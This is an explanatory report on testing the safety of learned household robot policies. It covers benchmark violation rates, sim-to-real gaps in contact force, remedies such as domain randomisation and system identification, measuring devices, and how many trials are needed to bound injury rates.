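A policy can have a low violation rate because it fails to complete most tasks. In SafeStage, GR00T N1.7 had the lowest violation rate for final-state hazards, 39%, but it completed only 11% of all tasks, so it rarely got far enough to leave anything in a dangerous position. Of the tasks it completed, 79% were unsafe, compared with 65% to 72% for the other three policies.

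In the assistive-care benchmark, VoxPoser, a method that plans motions from maps of good and bad positions, similarly used little force but failed most of its runs. Its median peak force was only 1.5 N, and none of its successful runs exceeded the force limit, even at the strictest setting. But it completed only 27.9% of runs, and in 68 of its 101 failures it made too little progress, often because it pressed too weakly to push or scrub.

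Huang and colleagues deal with this by dividing the number of violations by the number of opportunities for one. If a robot grasps 50 objects and drops 5, its rate is 10%, the same as for a robot that grasps 10 and drops 1. They also report coverage, the share of the relevant rules that a run tests. A robot that stalls after triggering two of eight rules has 25% coverage, and a lack of violations in that run doesn't show whether it would follow the other six.

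Failed runs in the SafeManip tests had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful runs, so a report that counted only unsafe successes would miss much of the danger. In one OopsieVerse task, moving food from a counter to a microwave, every successful run avoided damage, but only 20% of runs succeeded. Average health across all runs was 29, so the failed runs must have averaged about 12.

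### Simplified people and perfect information

The simulated people in these tests are much simpler than real ones. The moving hands in LIBERO-Safety follow straight lines or circles, and don't flinch or grab. The person in the assistive-care benchmark moves only when pushed. Its tissue is modeled on a manikin's, and its upper arm reuses the forearm's measurements. None of the main benchmarks measures injury to a toddler or a frail adult, or whether a push makes somebody fall, so their results leave out injuries from falls, such as a broken hip. Only OopsieVerse simulates damage from heat and liquid, and only to objects.

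The scoring software also reads exact positions, contacts and forces from the simulator, while the policies mostly work from camera images. This makes the scoring consistent, but a monitor relying on a real robot's sensors would miss some violations. Many of the policies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Simulated scores also may not predict how a policy behaves on hardware.

Finally, the tests are too small to measure rare injuries. SafeStage ran each policy 2,910 times with each type of prompt. A policy that had broken no limits in those 2,910 runs could still have a true violation rate of about 1 in 970, almost 38,000 times the earlier cap on serious scalds.

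## Whether limits kept in simulation hold on a real robot

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and on hardware. The gap is easy to notice when it makes a robot fail a task, such as dropping blocks that it stacked in the simulator, but it can go unnoticed when it affects only safety. For example, a robot may hand over a cup just as it did in simulation while pressing three times as hard on the person's hand.

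### What changes between the simulator and the kitchen

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of force-based grasping, attributes the gap between simulation and reality to perception, actuators, contact physics and situations missing from training. All four can affect a robot reaching for a cup in somebody's hand.

In simulation, the policy receives the hand's exact position. A real robot has to estimate it from a camera, and errors from calibration and lighting may make it aim a centimetre too deep. Its motors also respond late and its gears have slack, so the arm doesn't quite follow the commanded path. An unexpected load makes this worse. If the simulated gripper was empty and the real one holds 5 kg of laundry, the effective mass doubles from the 5 kg in the earlier examples to 10 kg. With the same braking force, the robot then needs 15 cm instead of 7.5 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s.

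Contact is especially hard to simulate. *Closing the Reality Gap* explains that most simulators use rigid bodies with simplified surfaces, because soft materials and changing friction take too long to compute. A policy trained with too much friction may let a real cup slip, and one trained on surfaces that are too soft may reach a real surface too fast. A person's hand also gives way, pulls back or closes around the gripper.

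In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026), a robot finger tapped a surface three times in the simulator MuJoCo and three times on hardware, with the same commands and controller settings. The forces in simulation and on hardware differed by 5.3 N (root-mean-square error). The test covered only one finger and one sequence of taps, but the difference is about a sixth of the illustrative 32 N limit for a toddler's face.

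Simulators can also make a robot look more dangerous than it is. In tests of *VLPSA* (2026), a safety filter for learned policies, the simulator sometimes recorded contact between objects that were visibly apart. Objects overlapped in 89% of the collisions recorded without the filter but in only 41% of those recorded with it, so the raw collision count may have understated how much the filter helped.

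### What 50 milliseconds of delay can do

Suppose a robot moving at 0.5 m/s responds 50 milliseconds later on hardware than in simulation. It travels another 2.5 cm (0.5 m/s × 0.05 s) before it begins to brake. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 8 cm in the same time, so the protective separation distance in the earlier example grows from 1.07 to 1.17 m.

Now suppose that a hand is resting against a wall at the exact point where the robot would have stopped without the delay. The simplest estimate of the force multiplies the extra distance by the stiffness of the hand, for which ISO's value is 75 N/mm:

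F = kx = 75 × 25 = 1,875 N

That is 13 times ISO's limit for a trapped hand, but it is far too high for a light arm. Compressing such a stiff spring by 25 mm takes 23 joules, and an effective mass of 5 kg moving at 0.5 m/s has only 0.6 joules. The robot is also braking by the time it arrives. If it brakes at 1.67 m/s², as in the earlier example, it reaches the hand at √(2 × 1.67 × 0.025) = 0.289 m/s. The peak force is then

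F = v√(k m_R) = 0.289 × √(75,000 × 5) ≈ 177 N

This is still above the 140 N limit. Without the delay, there would have been no contact. A gripper with the soft pad described earlier would press with about 61 N.

The second estimate is also limited because it treats the hand as a perfect spring and assumes that the motors do not keep driving the arm forward after contact. It also uses a fixed delay, but a computer that is usually 50 milliseconds late may occasionally be 200 milliseconds late, and the longer delays matter most for injuries.

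A slow safety filter causes the same problem. In *Layered Safety* (2026), a filter that planned ahead updated its commands too slowly for a real four-legged robot to avoid a moving obstacle, and it failed all ten trials. The remedy was to pair it with a simpler filter that ran in real time.

### Taking objects from a real palm

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a force limit in simulation and on people. Their robot arm picks small objects, such as a screw, out of a person's open palm, so some contact with the hand is hard to avoid. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for gentle contact and a penalty for any force above 50 N. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs, compared with 0.2% for the final policy.

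| | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot touched | A flat plate with the mass of a hand (0.5 kg) | The palms of 12 healthy people |
| Trials | 1,000 | 360 |
| Extra protection | None | A filter that caps the arm's kinetic energy |
| Force on the hand | 9.9 N on average | Below 10 N in every trial, and mostly below 3 N |
| Trials above 50 N | 0.2% | None |

(The paper also lists a single violation in simulation, which would be 0.1% of 1,000 runs.)

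The real arm stayed well within the limit. But the real robot had a filter that the simulated one lacked, so the comparison doesn't show whether the policy alone would have kept the limit. Mulkana and colleagues also asked the participants to be cautious, and some adjusted their hands to help the robot complete the pickup. The force readings came from a sensor in the robot's wrist, not from the palm.

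Mulkana and colleagues say that the energy cap guarantees a force below 50 N, but with ISO's values for the hand, it allows more. The cap is 0.30 joules for an assumed mass of 0.93 kg, which allows a speed of 0.80 m/s. In the two-mass model, an impact at that speed produces about 130 N on a free hand and 210 N on a trapped one. The forces stayed low because the robot arrived more slowly than the cap allowed, and a different policy with the same cap might produce higher forces.

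Accuracy transferred less well to the real arm. In 30 separate reaching trials, only half ended within 1 cm of the target, and the average vertical error was 4.2 cm. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the simulated and real arm, and partly to the filter, which suppressed small corrections near the target.

### When the task transfers and the limit does not

A robot can also keep succeeding at its task while its forces change, which is more worrying because a test of task success would miss it. *Tacinf* (2026) compares how policies with a sense of touch perform in simulation and on a real robot. One policy succeeded 99.0% of the time in simulation and 98.3% on hardware, but the error in its predicted grip force, measured against human demonstrations, rose almost sixfold, from 0.62 to 3.63. The forces the robot applied also differed from the predicted forces,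 which the paper attributes to the gripper controller's settings.

In *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained entirely in simulation pulled a star-shaped peg from its hole on a real arm in 20 out of 20 trials. The average peak force was 25.65 N. A force limit has to cover the hardest pull, which an average doesn't show.

The choice of safety measure can also hide a failure. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to drive around obstacles while limiting the safety penalty in its worst runs. They then ran it 500 times on a real Jackal, a wheeled robot.

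| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| "Safety rate" | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The real robot collided almost five times as often as the simulated one, although He and colleagues conclude from the last row that the policy kept its safety margins. Their safety rate is the share of moments at which a small sensor error would not lead to a collision in the next control step. A robot that drives safely for 190 steps and then spends 10 steps running into a chair scores 95%. For a home, the collision rate is the figure that matters. Part of the increase in collisions may come from the change of robot, since the simulation used a smaller model, the TurtleBot3.

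*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer failure on two robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to avoid obstacles and stay inside an arena, and the Go1 had to keep its joints away from the ends of their range. The policies were trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical parameters so that a policy does not rely on one set of values. They stayed within their violation budgets in simulation but went far over them on both real robots.

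### Remedies and what they cost

Domain randomisation failed in those tests partly because it applies the limit to the average over all versions of the simulator. Good behaviour in the easy versions can make up for violations in the hard ones, and the real robot may resemble a hard one. In a simulated test with the car, As and colleagues widened the throttle parameter's randomised range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still broke its limit.

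SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the versions disagree:

training cost = c + λv

Here c is the ordinary safety cost, v is the variance between the versions' predictions of what happens next, and λ sets how cautious the policy should be. If a sharp turn makes the car skid in some versions and grip in others, v is high and the policy learns to turn more gently. Policies trained this way kept to the limits on both real robots with little loss of performance. The Go1 lost about as much reward in the transfer as it did with ordinary randomisation, and the car did better because it stopped overshooting its goal.

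These results come from five trials per policy for the car and ten for the Go1. To choose λ, As and colleagues also used the real robots, starting with a high value and lowering it until the measured cost approached the budget. Their method is therefore safe when first run on a real robot only if the starting value is high enough.

A simpler remedy is to train against a tighter limit than the real one. If the force error is about 5.3 N, as in the finger taps, a developer might subtract twice that from the 32 N limit and train to 21 N. Since the permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, the robot would have to approach a third more slowly. Tightening the limit can still fail. In tests by As and colleagues, the car still broke the original limit on hardware after they cut its violation budget to zero in simulation. The training algorithm could not find a policy with no violations,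 and the tighter budget applied everywhere, including where the simulator was accurate.

The policy also needs its force limit as an input. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), a policy without this input could still insert the part, but it did not adjust enough to satisfy a tighter limit. Tightening the limit after training such a policy would change only how the robot's behavior is scored.

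Developers can also measure the real robot's delay, friction and mass and enter these values into the simulator, a process called system identification. This need not slow the robot down, but it takes laboratory time, and the values change as joints wear and owners attach new tools. Controller settings may also need adjusting for the real robot. *ForceHarness* (2026), a set of force-control tools for general-purpose AI models, moves the arm's target 5 to 12 times more slowly on hardware than in simulation. In free motion, it also lets the target get only 8 mm ahead of the real arm, instead of 30 mm. With the same spring stiffness, this reduces the push on an unexpected obstacle by almost three quarters, but the arm moves much more slowly.

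Adapting on the real robot corrects errors that nobody thought to model. *PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a robot that touches people with its whole arm and learns from their feedback how much force they accept in different places. After feedback, the robot updates its behaviour in a simulated copy of the scene before it continues. Making the copy's shapes less accurate increased the feedback the robot needed by only 12%. But each update took about 52 seconds at first, and people have to feel an unpleasant contact before they can complain about it, so learning from feedback is acceptable for discomfort but not for burns.

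A developer can also apply conformal prediction, described earlier, to paired trials by running the same motion in simulation and on the real robot and recording how far the real force exceeds the simulated one. With 99 such pairs, adding the largest excess to the next simulated force gives a bound that the real force should exceed at most 1% of the time in similar conditions. This margin applies to every motion, so a more accurate simulator lets the robot move faster within the same force limit.

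### Measuring a real contact

To check a hard collision, testers replace the person with a device that imitates one region of the body. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, describe the usual design. A layer of rubber or foam imitates soft tissue, and a spring behind it matches the stiffness of that region, such as 75 N/mm for the hand. A sensor records the force at least 1,000 times a second, and a film can record the pressure. The tester mounts the device where a hand or chest might be and lets the robot hit it. The force peaks on impact and then, if the robot keeps pressing, becomes steady. The tester compares the peak with the limit for brief contacts and the steady force with the limit for sustained ones.

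Zimmermann and colleagues compared three commercial devices by pushing them with a motor and striking them with a pendulum that carried 0.5 or 1 joule. With the same settings, the peak forces differed by about 5% on average and up to 10%. One device, whose moving part weighed about 1.5 kg, oscillated under fast movements and overshot the steady force by 10% to 25%.

A robot that presses a hand with almost exactly 140 N could therefore pass in one laboratory and fail in another. A home specification could require readings at least 10% below the limit, or at most 126 N here. Softer, thicker layers gave lower peak readings, and ISO specifies the stiffness of each body region but not the material of the soft layer. The home specification therefore also needs to state which layer to use, or a manufacturer could improve its result by choosing a softer one.

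A device bolted to a table represents a trapped body part. Testers have to correct the reading for the part's mass and movement to estimate the force on a part that can recoil. The device also represents an adult, not a child.

### How many trials are enough

If the robot breaks a limit with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate that the result cannot rule out with 95% confidence. When n is large, that rate is about 3/n, which is the rule used for the earlier estimates.

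| Trials without a violation | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If a robot completes 300 trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 1%. One violation raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to one in a million would require about three million handovers without a violation, which would take a single robot 5.7 years at one a minute, day and night.

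The 360 handovers in the ContactRL tests give a bound of 0.8% if they are independent. But the tests involved only 12 people, with 30 trials each, and the forces varied noticeably between people. A common correction for repeated trials divides the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's trials. If r is 0.1, an assumed value, the 360 trials count as about 92 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3%. Testing more people would lower the bound more than repeating trials with the same people.

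Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but the bound they give on the failure rate applies to the simulator. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports 5,000 simulated runs of a legged robot without a fall, an excessive impact or a forbidden contact. That bounds the rate of these failures at 0.06% per run on that simulated terrain. Each run lasted 10 seconds, so the whole test covers less than 14 hours of operation.

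### Combining three kinds of evidence

No single kind of test can establish a rate of one in a million before a robot is sold. Simulation can run that many trials, but the rate it gives may be wrong by an unknown factor. If real violations are five times as common as simulated ones, roughly the ratio for collisions in He and colleagues' study, a simulated rate of one in a million means a real rate of one in 200,000. Simulation is more useful for finding dangerous combinations, such as a heavy load, a wet floor and a child behind a door, so that engineers can focus their hardware trials on those.

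Component tests measure one protection at a time. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) tested a real arm commanded to push with 20 N against a rigid stop while its controller enforced a 5 N limit. The force settled within 1 N of the limit after 0.3 seconds on average. The test shows that the controller limits sustained pressing, but not the first impact, which ends before the force settles.

Such tests save many trials when an accident requires several failures at once. In the earlier scald example, the camera must miss the child, the arm must tip the mug and the lid must leak. If each failure happens at most once in 100 trials, and the failures are independent, all three happen together at most once in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 410 failure-free trials of each component, or roughly 1,200 in total, compared with three million trials of the whole system. To look for shared causes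 of failure, testers should check the lid on a mug that a robot has just dropped, and the arm in the poor light that makes the camera miss the child.

Monitored use can reveal the connections that these tests miss. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of contact-rich tasks that recordings of failures and near misses are scarce. A manufacturer could collect them by starting with adult volunteers, low speeds and lukewarm drinks, and recording the safety margin of every contact. Light bumps happen often enough that the manufacturer could compare their rate with the simulator's prediction within weeks. If they happen far more often than predicted, the manufacturer has no reason to trust the simulator's figure for broken bones.

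Data from a robot already in use can also help check its next policy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a test called Dejavu, which the new policy must pass before it moves the robot. Until then, the robot keeps running its old, safe policy and records its actions and safety costs. The test gives more weight to actions that the new policy would have chosen more often. If the old policy takes an action 20% of the time and the new one would take it 40% of the time, the weight is 2. The test multiplies the weights along a run and applies them to the run's costs to estimate the new policy's average cost. The manufacturer installs the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on that estimate is below the limit.

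A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it can increase the data needed. When the recorded costs are noisy, halving the gap between the new policy's true cost and the limit can quadruple the number of runs needed. The test also divides a chosen maximum risk of error, 10% in the experiments, among all future updates. In three environments, Dejavu kept to its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. However, the "real" environments were also simulations, with up to 10 million steps of data.

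Dejavu has two weaknesses for a home. It assumes that the surroundings stay the same, which would no longer be true after the arrival of a new baby or carpet. It also limits only the average cost, so it could show that an update doesn't make the robot bump people more often, but the result wouldn't reflect an injury too rare to appear in the old policy's records.
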